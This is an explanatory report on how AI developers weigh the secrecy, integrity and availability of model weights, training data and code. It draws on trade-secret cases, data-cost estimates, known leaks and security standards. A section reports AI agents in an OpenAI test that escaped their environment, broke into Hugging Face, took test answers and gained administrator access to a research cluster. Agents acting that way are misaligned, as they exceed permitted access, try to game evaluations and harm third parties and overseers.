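The Supreme Court declined to hear Tata's appeal in June 2026, which leaves the disagreement between the courts unresolved, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory* (2026). Lawyers disagree about which side the Seventh Circuit in Chicago has taken. Faegre Drinker groups it with the Second Circuit, while Farella groups it with the Fifth.

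Judges can also consider development cost in criminal cases, where a larger loss can mean a longer sentence. The federal sentencing guidelines, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, let a judge estimate the loss from stolen secrets by "the cost of developing that information or the reduction in the value". These two amounts can differ greatly when the owner still has the information.

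In *United States v. Xue*, a case over secrets stolen from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, prosecutors put the loss at more than $550 million and the defence at zero. Nobody disputed that the company had suffered no actual monetary loss, so the two sides argued over how much harm the defendants had intended. The trial court rejected the prosecutors' figure because development cost and market value alone did not prove that the defendants intended a loss that large, according to Law360's *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities*.

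Defense lawyers have now made the same argument in an AI case. In August 2026, Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was awaiting sentencing for stealing AI trade secrets after a judge overturned part of the conviction. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show any intent to cause one.

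A stolen frontier model could fit the Second Circuit's exceptions better than TriZetto's secrets did, because a thief abroad might ignore an injunction, build a competing service or publish the weights. Avoided cost would then be a reasonable starting point for damages. But it could overstate the thief's gain if an open-weight model would have done the same job, and the owner's loss if the owner was about to replace the model anyway.

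## When should training data or code rank above the weights?

Training data should rank above the weights when its owner could not collect it again, or when exposing it would harm the people it describes. Code and know-how should rank above the weights when a well-equipped rival could use a stolen technique in many later models. The cost of writing all the training data is the best-known figure in favour of ranking data higher, but it is a poor guide to what a developer would lose.

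### What the training text would cost to write

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, usually without payment from the developer. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated that paying people to write the training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

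They assumed low wages. Their imaginary writers produce 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. One word then costs:

$3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) = $0.0021

If the $54 million model from the earlier sections was trained on 10 trillion words, writing those words would cost $21 billion, about 400 times the computing bill. Kandpal and Raffel put the ratio at about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. They also found that the Encyclopaedia Britannica cost about 400 times more to produce than their rate would predict.

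A developer that had to pay for every word would order far less text, though, and would not commission trillions of words of forum posts and shop listings. Kandpal and Raffel want developers to compensate the people who wrote the data, so the value of that labour is the right figure for their purpose. An owner ranking its assets needs the cost of getting another copy, and Kandpal and Raffel describe scraping web text as virtually free.

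A spare copy is also quick to make and cheap to store. Copying the 63 TB of prepared Apertus data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 14 hours. Storing it costs about $1,260 a month, at $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

Data that people label for a developer is different, because the developer pays for it. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, found that the estimated 2024 revenues of the main data-labelling companies totalled about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's leading models. This comparison probably overstates the relative cost of data, since the revenues include sales to every customer, while the computing cost covers only the final runs of a few released models.

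Zhu and Kang's two examples of single models are clearer. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, took $360 of computing to train, and they estimate that its 600 annotations cost about $60,000. MiniMax-M1 took about $500,000 of computing and used some 140,000 training problems, which would have cost $14 million at $100 each. The $100 is a guess, and problems copied from another model's answers would cost much less. But even at a tenth of these prices, the data would have cost more than the computing for each model.

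### Which data could an owner get again?

The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes measured in laboratories, was extremely expensive to create but is very cheap to copy. *Impact*, a page from RCSB PDB, the American organisation that helps run the archive, puts the cost of replacing the archive's contents at more than $20 billion, or $100,000 for each of more than 200,000 structures. The structures take up little more than a terabyte, and users download about 5 million files a day, according to RCSB PDB, so a laboratory that lost its copy could have another within a day.

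Drug companies have measured hundreds of thousands of further protein structures and keep them secret, according to *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* in the newsletter Understanding AI. A company that lost the only copy of 1,000 of these structures would have to spend about $100 million to measure them again.

| Data | Cost of creating it | Cost of getting it again |
|---|---|---|
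| 10 trillion words of public web text | $21 billion at $3.85 an hour | Downloading and processing |
| Protein Data Bank | More than $20 billion | Downloading about 1 TB |
| 1,000 private protein structures | $100 million | $100 million |
| 5,000 doctors' ratings, from the earlier example | $375,000 | $375,000 |
| Scans of patients before treatment | Cost of the scans | Impossible to repeat |

The last row is the strongest case for putting data first. A hospital cannot go back and scan past patients as they were before treatment. The same applies to measurements of an earthquake or a factory breakdown. An owner who loses the only copy of such data cannot replace it at any price.

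Even public web text is not quite the same when a developer collects it again. Many websites now use a file called robots.txt to ask AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, to stay away. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the share of tokens in major training collections covered by these requests rose from almost none in April 2023 to more than 5 per cent in April 2024, and to over a quarter for tokens from the best-maintained sites. Popular sites refuse most often. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 13.4 per cent of the 100,000 most visited sites block OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 25.2 per cent of the top thousand.

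A developer that respected robots.txt files when replacing lost training data would also end up with a worse collection than the one it lost. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a finding that 60 per cent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. The developer could ignore the files, since they are only requests, but it would risk lawsuits.

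A new crawl would also contain more text written by AI. In a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent, and the share has been rising since late 2022. It also mentions a study that put the share at 35 per cent among newly published sites. Old crawls are therefore worth keeping, although a developer that used Common Crawl, which publishes free copies of much of the web, can still download earlier releases.

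Training data may become more expensive to replace as developers use less public text. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, because most useful data is private or has to come from experts. This is one commentator's forecast, but if it is roughly right, more training data will belong in the lower rows of the table.

### Weights cannot give back the data

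An owner that loses the weights can train an equivalent model from the data and code, but cannot recover the training data from the weights alone, because a model can store only a tiny part of what it was trained on.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this room by training small language models on random strings of bits. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. As the researchers added more data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Other research gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). For a model with 70 billion weights, 3.6 bits per weight comes to:

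70 billion × 3.6 ÷ 8 = 31.5 billion bytes, or about 32 GB

That is 0.05 per cent of the 63 TB of Apertus data. Text is repetitive, so it is fairer to use the data's compressed size. If the data shrank to a tenth of its size, the model could still hold only 0.5 per cent of it. The estimate comes from experiments on models with at most 1.5 billion weights, but it would have to be 200 times too low for a 70-billion-weight model to hold all the compressed data.

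When trained on ordinary text, the models stored individual passages until they ran out of capacity. After that, they relied more on general patterns and kept less of each passage.

A model can have enough capacity to memorize a small fine-tuning set. Morris and colleagues, who built the substitute datasets described in the section on fine-tuning, note that such sets often take up less than 1 GB and that models can easily memorize them. At 10 kilobytes each, the insurer's 2,000 claims might take up 20 MB. If the capacity of 3.6 bits per weight also holds for adapters, an adapter with 200 million weights could memorize 90 MB. A thief might therefore recover some claims from the adapter, but the owner could not count on recovering them all.

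OpenAI has had to search for training data it had deleted. In a letter to a federal court in New York, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had removed two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, from its systems in July 2022. It had trained GPT-3 on both and GPT-3.5 on parts of them. When authors suing it for copyright infringement asked for the collections, OpenAI could not at first find any copies. It searched for surviving copies and for documents it could use to reconstruct the data, and eventually recovered both collections.

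GPT-3.5 remained in service for months after the deletion. A finished model runs without its training data, so the owner may not notice the loss until it wants to train again or a court asks for the data.

Protein models show how having the weights differs from having the code and data needed to train them. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, it published the weights and a general description but left out the training code and some of the prepared data. Many research groups settled for fine-tuning the published weights because preparing the data again was so expensive. OpenFold, an academic project, prepared the data again with four million hours of donated computing and wrote its own training code.

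In 2024, Google DeepMind initially kept the weights of AlphaFold 3 secret but published a paper with details of the training. Within months, ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery had released models that followed the paper. According to Understanding AI, OpenFold's own version has used about $17 million of computing, and OpenFold's founder estimates that the dataset alone cost around $15 million to make.

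A good description therefore let other teams largely replace the secret weights of AlphaFold 3, whereas the public weights of AlphaFold 2 had not made up for the missing data. Those teams were experts, however, and could start from the public Protein Data Bank, and some of their models were only partial replacements. A description would have helped them much less if the model had been trained on private measurements.

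### What is a stolen technique worth?

In a 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the main case for ranking algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models, above weights. Their definition covers insights into training a model, improving it afterwards, and running it more cheaply. It also covers ways of cleaning and selecting data, but not the raw data. A developer might therefore have good reason to protect the filters that select its web text, even if it has no reason to keep the text itself secret.

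A thief who steals weights gets one model, which will become outdated, while a thief who steals a training technique can apply it to several generations of models. RAND calls this a "generative advantage". Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before its publication could have made every later language model they trained much more useful.

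The thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to benefit. Suppose a technique cuts training costs by 20 per cent and remains useful for two years. A company that spends $1 billion a year on training saves $400 million, while one that spends $20 million saves $8 million. In an earlier example, stealing weights was worth at most $60 million. The technique is worth more than that only to a thief that spends over $150 million a year on training:

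$150 million × 20% × 2 years = $60 million

MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million in the years that Denain and Wu studied, which puts them on either side of this line. Epoch AI observes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two combined, and that developers in their position try to keep up by using computing more efficiently. So they have a strong reason to want a stolen technique, and they have enough processors to use it.

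A thief with fewer resources could sell the technique to a company that has more. Some techniques also need little computing. RAND warns that a small team, or even one person, could use such techniques to strengthen a finished model that anyone can download. If the improvement made the model dangerous, stealing the technique could do as much public harm as stealing weights.

RAND argues that some techniques are more valuable than a single model, but it does not try to measure how much an owner would lose if any particular technique were stolen. The argument is convincing for a technique that rivals would not soon discover on their own, but much weaker for one they would find within weeks.

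### Why compact ideas are hard to contain

RAND uses four properties to judge how hard an insight is to protect. Size is the amount of information in the insight, which can range from a few sentences describing a prompt format to tens of thousands of lines of code for a training system. Access is the number of people who need to know it for their work. Medium is where it exists, such as in code, slides or someone's memory. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the finished product. Competitors quickly notice that a model reasons before answering, but a subtle change to its training may leave no visible sign.

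How much a thief would want the insight also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily the insight can be applied to other models, hardware or tasks. Shelf life depends on how soon a better technique replaces it and how soon somebody else discovers it.

Small size is the hardest of these problems to solve. A 100-megabit connection can send a thousand-word summary of an insight, about 6 kilobytes, in half a millisecond, but takes 44 hours to send 2 TB of weights. Participants in RAND's workshop said the attention mechanism behind today's language models is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relationship between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

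Knowing what does not work can also be valuable, and is just as easy to pass on. A former employee could save a new employer months of experiments by telling them that an approach failed, without copying any files.

The evidence comes from 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten taking part remotely, and from eight individual interviews RAND held. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for attackers of different strengths. They were most worried about attacks that work through people, including employees who give away secrets in casual conversation or conference talks. They thought even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because such attacks depend mainly on the owner's mistakes.

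RAND lists 44 methods of attack, 38 of them from its earlier study of weights. The six new ones include looking over someone's shoulder and drawing an employee into conversation. An internal coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may also reveal a restricted technique to an employee without permission to see it.

Most of the experts worked in security, and only one had expertise in AI research. They were well qualified to judge how ideas leak, but less qualified to judge which ideas are worth stealing or how soon a rival would discover them on its own.

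### The case for keeping weights first

Stolen weights are useful at once, and to many more thieves than a stolen technique, including those who could never train a model themselves. When the main concern is dangerous misuse, this is a good reason to rank the weights of a highly capable model first for secrecy, even though a technique may be worth more in the long run.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights are also easier to protect than insights because an owner can keep them in one place. From the second of RAND's five security levels upwards, weights stay on servers and never on laptops, which rules out many attacks. Ideas cannot be confined this way because researchers need them to do their jobs, so the main defence for insights is compartmentalization, or giving each team only the information it needs.

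The highest level of RAND's plan for protecting insights bans remote work on them, restricts travel and includes on-site living quarters. The experts agreed that such measures would be costly but disagreed about when they would be worth it. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypting disks and removing access when employees leave. A developer can take these steps without deciding whether its ideas are worth more than its weights.

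Stolen weights can reveal some techniques, so RAND adds its measures for protecting techniques to those for protecting weights. A developer whose techniques are its most valuable secret would still need to secure its weights.

A hospital or an insurer should still rank personal records first for secrecy, because exposing them harms patients or customers whether or not the thief can use the model.

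### Which asset comes first under which conditions?

The priorities for preventing theft may not hold for tampering. RAND's study of insights deals with secrecy and mentions other kinds of harm only briefly. Someone who alters a model in use can harm its users immediately, but the owner can restore a clean copy. Tampering with the training data or code can affect every model trained afterwards, including one trained to remove the fault. An owner that trains often should therefore worry most about data and code, while one that trained once and now serves millions of people should worry most about the weights.

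For availability, the owner has to weigh an immediate loss against a permanent one. Losing the weights stops income immediately, but the owner can use the data and code to train an equivalent model. Losing unique data may go unnoticed for a year and then prove irreversible. Since copies cost little, the first step is to find out which assets exist in only one place.

An owner may meet several of the conditions in the table and would then have to compare how much harm each loss would do.

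| Asset | First for secrecy when | First for integrity when | First for availability when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model is clearly ahead of open-weight models or has a dangerous ability, and many thieves could run it but not train it | Many people rely on the model now, and the owner rarely retrains it | Income depends on the model, few copies exist, and the data and code have backups |
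| Training data | It contains personal or confidential records, or measurements that no rival has | The owner trains on it repeatedly, or outsiders can alter its sources | Nobody could collect it again, and no second copy exists |
| Code and know-how | A rival with computing power and skilled staff could use a technique in several later models and would not soon discover it | The same code trains, converts or runs many models | A few people know the recipe, and nobody has written it down |

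## What do known leaks, thefts and acts of sabotage show?

There is no publicly documented case of an outsider stealing the finished weights of a leading language model. In the known incidents, researchers or customers passed on files they were allowed to have, intruders took what they found on a breached system, an engineer copied confidential designs, and an intern disrupted other people's training jobs. These few cases show that the three kinds of loss are very different in practice, and that owners can do little once a copy has left their systems.

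### Three models that escaped

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. It offered the weights free to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan.

The LLaMA leak took away Meta's control over who used the model and for what. Meta had some copies removed from public websites, but it could not remove those on private computers. It still had its own files, so it did not have to repeat the training, which had taken about a million GPU-hours for the largest model, or roughly $2 million at $2 an hour. It also lost no sales, because it wasn't selling the model. Five months later, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, which suggests that exclusivity had never been worth much to the company.

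In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model with 70 billion weights to a public website. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had made it by further training Meta's open-weight Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that its weights were stored in fewer bits, with some loss of precision. It also carried a watermark, which can help an owner find out whose copy leaked but not recover it. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. The company released a stronger model, Mistral Large, within a month, so the leaked one was soon outdated.

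NovelAI had more to lose because it sells AI-written stories and AI-generated pictures by subscription. In October 2022, days after the company launched its image generator, an intruder broke into its code repositories, and its source code and image models were soon circulating online. NovelAI had fine-tuned the models from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, so the fine-tuning was the only part that customers could not already get for free. After the leak, anyone with a suitable graphics card could make similar pictures without a subscription, and hobbyists blended the weights into their own models. NovelAI could still run its service and train better models, but it could not regain exclusive use of the stolen ones.

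LLaMA's training probably cost far more than NovelAI's fine-tuning, but only NovelAI had subscription income at stake. Ranking the two thefts by regeneration cost would therefore wrongly put LLaMA first.

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The first two cases are compatible with that finding, because the files seem to have come from people with permission to hold them. NovelAI is harder to reconcile with it, since an intruder did take NovelAI's weights. The finding holds if it covers only general-purpose models, the report's subject, because the stolen models only generated images. An organisation that fine-tunes models should still count NovelAI as a theft of weights, since its own files are more like NovelAI's than like a frontier model.

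### The Fireworks breaches of October 2026

The closest case since then involves Fireworks AI, an American company whose servers other firms use to train and run models. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, quotes the company confirming that a breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of customers. "Secrets" here means credentials such as passwords and access keys.

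Fireworks noticed the misuse of an internal credential on 6 October. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the company's first notice reported no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. The updated notice of 9 November said customers' models had been exposed. Press accounts differ on which breach exposed the models. Claims Journal links their exposure to the early October breach, while the Chinese report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) says the second breach caused the wider leak of customer data.

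"Incomplete" could mean that the intruders got only some of the pieces into which a large model is split, in which case they may be unable to load it. It could also mean that they got a whole checkpoint from an unfinished training run, which would work, though perhaps not very well. Access to a file also doesn't prove that anyone copied it. The notice therefore establishes that intruders reached some customers' weights, but it doesn't confirm that they stole a working model.

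The intruders probably wanted access they could resell, rather than the weights. Fireworks blames a financially motivated group and connects the breaches with a wider series of attacks in which criminals take over companies' access to AI models and resell it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in one day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. A working login is worth more to these criminals than a copy of the weights because the victim pays for the computing, so they need no processors of their own.

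The best-documented harm to a customer also came from a stolen credential. The coding company Cursor traced a later intrusion to a stolen Fireworks access key (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). On 29 October the attackers put a malicious copy of a popular programming extension into Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers. Within weeks, a confidentiality breach at Fireworks had allowed attackers to tamper with software distributed through Cursor.

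Fireworks could cancel and replace the stolen credentials, which it could not have done with a stolen model. 杨 reports that Fireworks also suspended self-service uploads and downloads of datasets and moved some training to a more isolated system. Greig reports that Notion, a maker of workplace software, switched off a product feature that relied on Fireworks and deleted its data there. Deleting the data prevented further exposure but did not affect any files the intruders might already have.

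### A disrupted research project at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024, after rumours had spread online, that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. The intern reportedly denied responsibility.

According to the rumours, the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products and main language models were unaffected. In November it asked a Beijing court to order the intern to pay 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and apologise publicly.

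At $2.50 per processor-hour, $1.1 million pays for a little over two days on 8,000 processors, and $20 million for about six weeks. Either figure is possible, depending on how far back the last good checkpoint was.

The lawsuit is better evidence than ByteDance's public denial that the direct loss was well below the rumoured amount, because the company had a reason to play down the harm in public but to claim as much as it could prove in court. The claim may still leave out harm that is hard to prove, such as the time researchers spent looking for faults in their own code, or a good idea they abandoned because the sabotaged experiment seemed to fail.

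The intern did not need to copy the weights or send anything out of the building, so limits on how fast data can leave a server would not have helped.

### What OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets. An intruder who altered files there could affect a very large number of users. OpenAI had given the agents difficult cybersecurity tasks and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped from the test environment and searched for answers to the tasks.

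Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were involved and said they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. According to OpenAI's technical report in August, the models ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets for the website and downloaded four private code repositories.

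The known losses were mainly of confidentiality, and they affected data, code and credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. Test answers lose much of their value once they are public, because a developer can no longer tell whether a model has solved a task or seen the solution.

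Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. It made a stronger claim about its own software packages, which it had "verified clean". A company can compare its own packages with known good versions, but users upload the models and may change them at any time. The agents had also found 14 users' credentials that allowed changes to files on the site. Anyone who had recorded a model's hash before July could check whether that file had changed. A general finding of no evidence is weaker than such a check, especially when published within days of the intrusion.

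The agents gained nothing from the break-in, which did not improve their scores. OpenAI found that most of those working on the test already had the answer but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had obtained it. Hugging Face still suffered a considerable loss, because it had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

The incident also disrupted OpenAI's own work. The agents obtained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and the company delayed training runs for its frontier models while it responded. OpenAI considered the research model that had done most of the damage too dangerous to leave in use. It deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its researchers from using it, which made the weights unavailable to the company itself, at least for a time.

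### Google's designs and Mercor's data

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. A judge later overturned part of the conviction. The stolen documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer, but they contained no model that a thief could run. They were valuable because they could help a company with money and engineers build its own training clusters, which fits the view that know-how is worth most to a well-equipped rival.

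Google kept its originals, and investigators seized Ding's devices and accounts. They could do more to recover the copies than the owners of the leaked models could, because Ding's files had not spread across the internet. But prosecutors said that Ding began copying in May 2022, and Google discovered the full extent only at the end of 2023. Nobody can be sure what he read, remembered or showed to others in that time.

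Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training material for AI developers. In spring 2026, it confirmed that it had suffered a security incident after criminals attacked open-source software that many firms use. The incident put data at risk. A group claiming responsibility advertised several terabytes of stolen data, but it had an incentive to exaggerate because it was trying to sell the data. Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor.

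A breach like this can expose the experts' personal details, and backups can't undo that exposure. It can also expose the tasks and grading instructions that the developers paid for, from which a competitor could learn what the next models are being trained to do. Developers can lose such data through a supplier even if their own servers are secure.

### How much can so few cases support?

| Incident | Asset | Kind of loss | What the owner could recover |
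|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Fine-tuned image models and code | Confidentiality | Service continued, exclusivity did not return |
| Meta, 2023 | LLaMA weights | Confidentiality | Some public copies removed |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | Confidentiality | Little, but a better model soon followed |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Training jobs of a research project | Integrity | Claimed $1.1 million in court |
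| Google, copied 2022–2023 | Chip and supercomputer designs | Confidentiality | Devices and accounts seized |
| Mercor, 2026 | Data held by a supplier | Confidentiality | Lost secrecy cannot be restored |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Internal data, code and credentials | Mainly confidentiality | Machines rebuilt, credentials replaced |
| Fireworks, 2026 | Credentials, datasets and incomplete models | Confidentiality | Credentials replaced, copied files beyond reach |

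The public learned about the LLaMA, Mistral and NovelAI leaks because somebody put the files online. A government or rival company that stole weights for its own use would keep them private, and the owner might never notice. We therefore learn more from the known cases about people who publish stolen models than about the attackers frontier developers fear most, so it would be a mistake to rank assets by how often they appear in this table.

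Known cases of sabotage have a similar bias. Training jobs that keep failing attract attention, but a small change that makes a model slightly worse, or unsafe in rare situations, may be mistaken for an ordinary disappointing result.

Even a company that is monitoring its systems can take a long time to understand what has happened. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another on a shared internal server on 12 May. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access later that month, and an alert on 27 June led staff to investigate, but they decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. At Fireworks, a month passed between the first notice and the one that mentioned models.

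Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about breaches. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks was in talks for an investment that would value it at $30 billion or more, and news of a breach could have hurt those talks. But the intruders had reached data belonging to some of its more than 10,000 customers, so it had people to notify. A developer that loses a copy of its own weights may have no customer data to report and can more easily keep quiet. This difference alone could make data breaches seem more common than weight thefts.

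A simple calculation shows how much could stay hidden. Suppose that owners notice half of all weight thefts and disclose a fifth of those they notice. Each theft then has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, and the chance that none of N thefts is public is:

0.9<sup>N</sup>

If each theft has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the probability that all of them stay hidden is 59 per cent for five thefts and 12 per cent for 20. If owners notice only a fifth of thefts and disclose a tenth of those, each theft has a 2 per cent chance of becoming public, and the probability that all stay hidden is 67 per cent for 20 thefts and 2 per cent for 200. These rates are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the thefts are independent. Under either set of guesses, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence against a handful of thefts and fairly good evidence against hundreds.

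The incidents mainly show what can happen. People with legitimate access do leak weights, so an owner has to plan for them as well as for outside intruders.

The cases cannot show how much harm the theft of a frontier model would do. The LLaMA leak caused no known catastrophe, but the largest LLaMA model was much less capable than today's leading models, so the theft of one of those might do more harm.

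## How do standards and laws classify these assets?

Security standards leave each organisation to grade its own assets by the harm their loss would cause, and none of the main standards ranks model weights above data or code in general. Rules in the European Union and California do single out weights, but they apply to a few frontier developers and address theft and tampering much more than loss.

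### Three grades and one overall level

FIPS 199, the American federal standard from the first section, grades each kind of loss by its likely effect on the organisation and on individuals. A limited effect is low, a serious one is moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one is high. In NIST's examples, the impact is low if an agency can still do its main work but noticeably less well, and high if it can no longer perform one of its main functions. Significant harm to people is a moderate impact, or a high one if it involves death or life-threatening injury.

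An agency first grades each type of information it holds for confidentiality, integrity and availability, then gives the computer system the highest grade in each category. One of NIST's examples is a power plant that supplies a military installation. Its sensor readings don't need to be secret but must be correct and available, so they are graded "not applicable", high and high. The administrative records on the same system are graded low in all three categories, so the system starts at low, high and high. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because exposing details of the system itself could also do harm.

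A second standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), sets a system's overall level at the highest of its three grades. That level determines the minimum set of protections. NIST uses the highest grade because the three kinds of loss depend on one another, so a failure in one usually affects the others.

Federal agencies must follow both standards, except for classified information and national security systems. Private companies that run critical infrastructure may choose to use the standards.

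### Unreleased weights and a hospital's adapter

For a frontier model that is finished but not yet released, confidentiality is high because a thief could use the model to compete with the developer, or remove its refusals and help somebody build a weapon. Integrity is moderate because nobody relies on the model yet, provided the developer has a clean earlier checkpoint and will test the model again before release. Availability is also moderate because losing access would delay the launch, but the developer could keep selling its current model. The integrity and availability ratings would probably rise on release. If the developer had only one copy, integrity would already be high, because the federal definition counts destruction as a loss of integrity.

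Suppose a hospital trains an adapter for an open-weight model on the notes of a few thousand patients, and doctors use it to draft discharge letters that include drug doses. Someone who stole the adapter might recover some patients' details or work out whose records the hospital used. This could seriously harm those patients but would rarely endanger their lives, so confidentiality is moderate. It would have to be high if the hospital expected a major financial loss from such a leak, and the same test applies to the insurer's claims files. Integrity is high because an altered adapter that put wrong doses into letters could kill someone. Availability is low because doctors can write the letters themselves.

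| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer's unreleased weights | High | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Hospital's adapter | Moderate | High | Low | High |

Training cost affects these grades only through the harm a loss would cause. An adapter trained with $60 of computing can therefore reach the same overall level as weights trained with $54 million of it.

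### What the overall level hides

Both assets are rated high overall, but for different reasons. The developer most fears that someone else will get a copy, while the hospital most fears that the file will be changed. A planner who saw only the overall rating would start both with the same protections, and the hospital would pay for more secrecy and backup capacity than it needs. NIST allows agencies to tailor the protections, but they can do so sensibly only if they record the separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

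NIST's reason for using a single level fits some attacks on models better than others. An intruder with an administrator's password can often both copy and change files, and the key stolen from Fireworks led to tampering at Cursor. But an employee who copies a weights file does not damage the original.

The overall level also doesn't show which file produced it. The hospital's base model is public, so it doesn't need to be kept secret. But if it shares a server with the adapter and the patients' notes, the whole server gets the highest grade of any file on it for each kind of loss, and the hospital protects 140 GB of public weights as strictly as medical records.

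Checkpoints raise a similar problem because each organisation defines its own types of information. A developer that treats all the checkpoints from a run as one type gives the first day's checkpoint the same grade as the last day's. It could grade the early ones lower, but a late full training checkpoint should get the same grade as the finished weights, since anyone who has it has nearly the same model.

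The federal method's three levels are too few to rank a developer's most important assets. The developer's weights, training techniques and private data could all be rated high for confidentiality. All three would then need strong protection, but the ratings wouldn't help the developer decide which to secure first when money or staff are short.

### What the US government means by a high value asset

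In the American government, "high value asset" is a formal designation. Mulvaney (2018), in *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies*, a memo from the White House budget office, lets agencies use it on any of three grounds:

- The information, or the system that handles it, is of high value to the government or its adversaries.
- The agency cannot carry out its most essential functions on time without it.
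- It serves a critical function in keeping the civilian government secure and resilient.

The first ground differs from FIPS 199 because it includes an asset's value to an adversary. A foreign government might gain a great deal from a copied file even if the agency that owned it lost little. The same can be true of stolen model weights.

The high value asset designation covers only federal information and systems, including systems that contractors run for an agency. A private developer's weights therefore do not qualify, however valuable they are, but a copy that the developer runs for an agency could. The agency would have to report such an asset to the Department of Homeland Security and have its security assessed. If the agency decided not to fix a weakness found in the assessment, its head would have to sign a letter accepting the risk.

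CISA's *Secure High Value Assets* suggests the first two grounds to organisations in general. A frontier developer's weights would probably qualify on both, but the hospital's adapter would probably qualify on neither, even though an error in it could kill a patient. The label "high value asset" is therefore a poor substitute for separately grading how much an asset's integrity matters.

### Data and weights side by side in the European standard

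ETSI adopted a European standard on AI security in December 2025, having developed it from the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The standard applies to AI systems of all sizes, so both the developer and the hospital could follow it. ETSI did not design it for academics who build systems only for research.

ETSI's only sentence on the secrecy of data and weights requires developers to put "proportionate protections in place" where either could be confidential. It does not rank one above the other, so an organisation still needs a method, such as the federal grades, to decide what is proportionate.

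Other provisions are stricter about data. Non-public training data may be present only in the environments used for training and development. The same rule could not apply to weights, because they have to leave those environments before anyone can use the model. ETSI also wants developers to record where and when they obtained public training data, including the address of each web page. If a website turns out to have contained poisoned text, the developer can then check whether it used that text.

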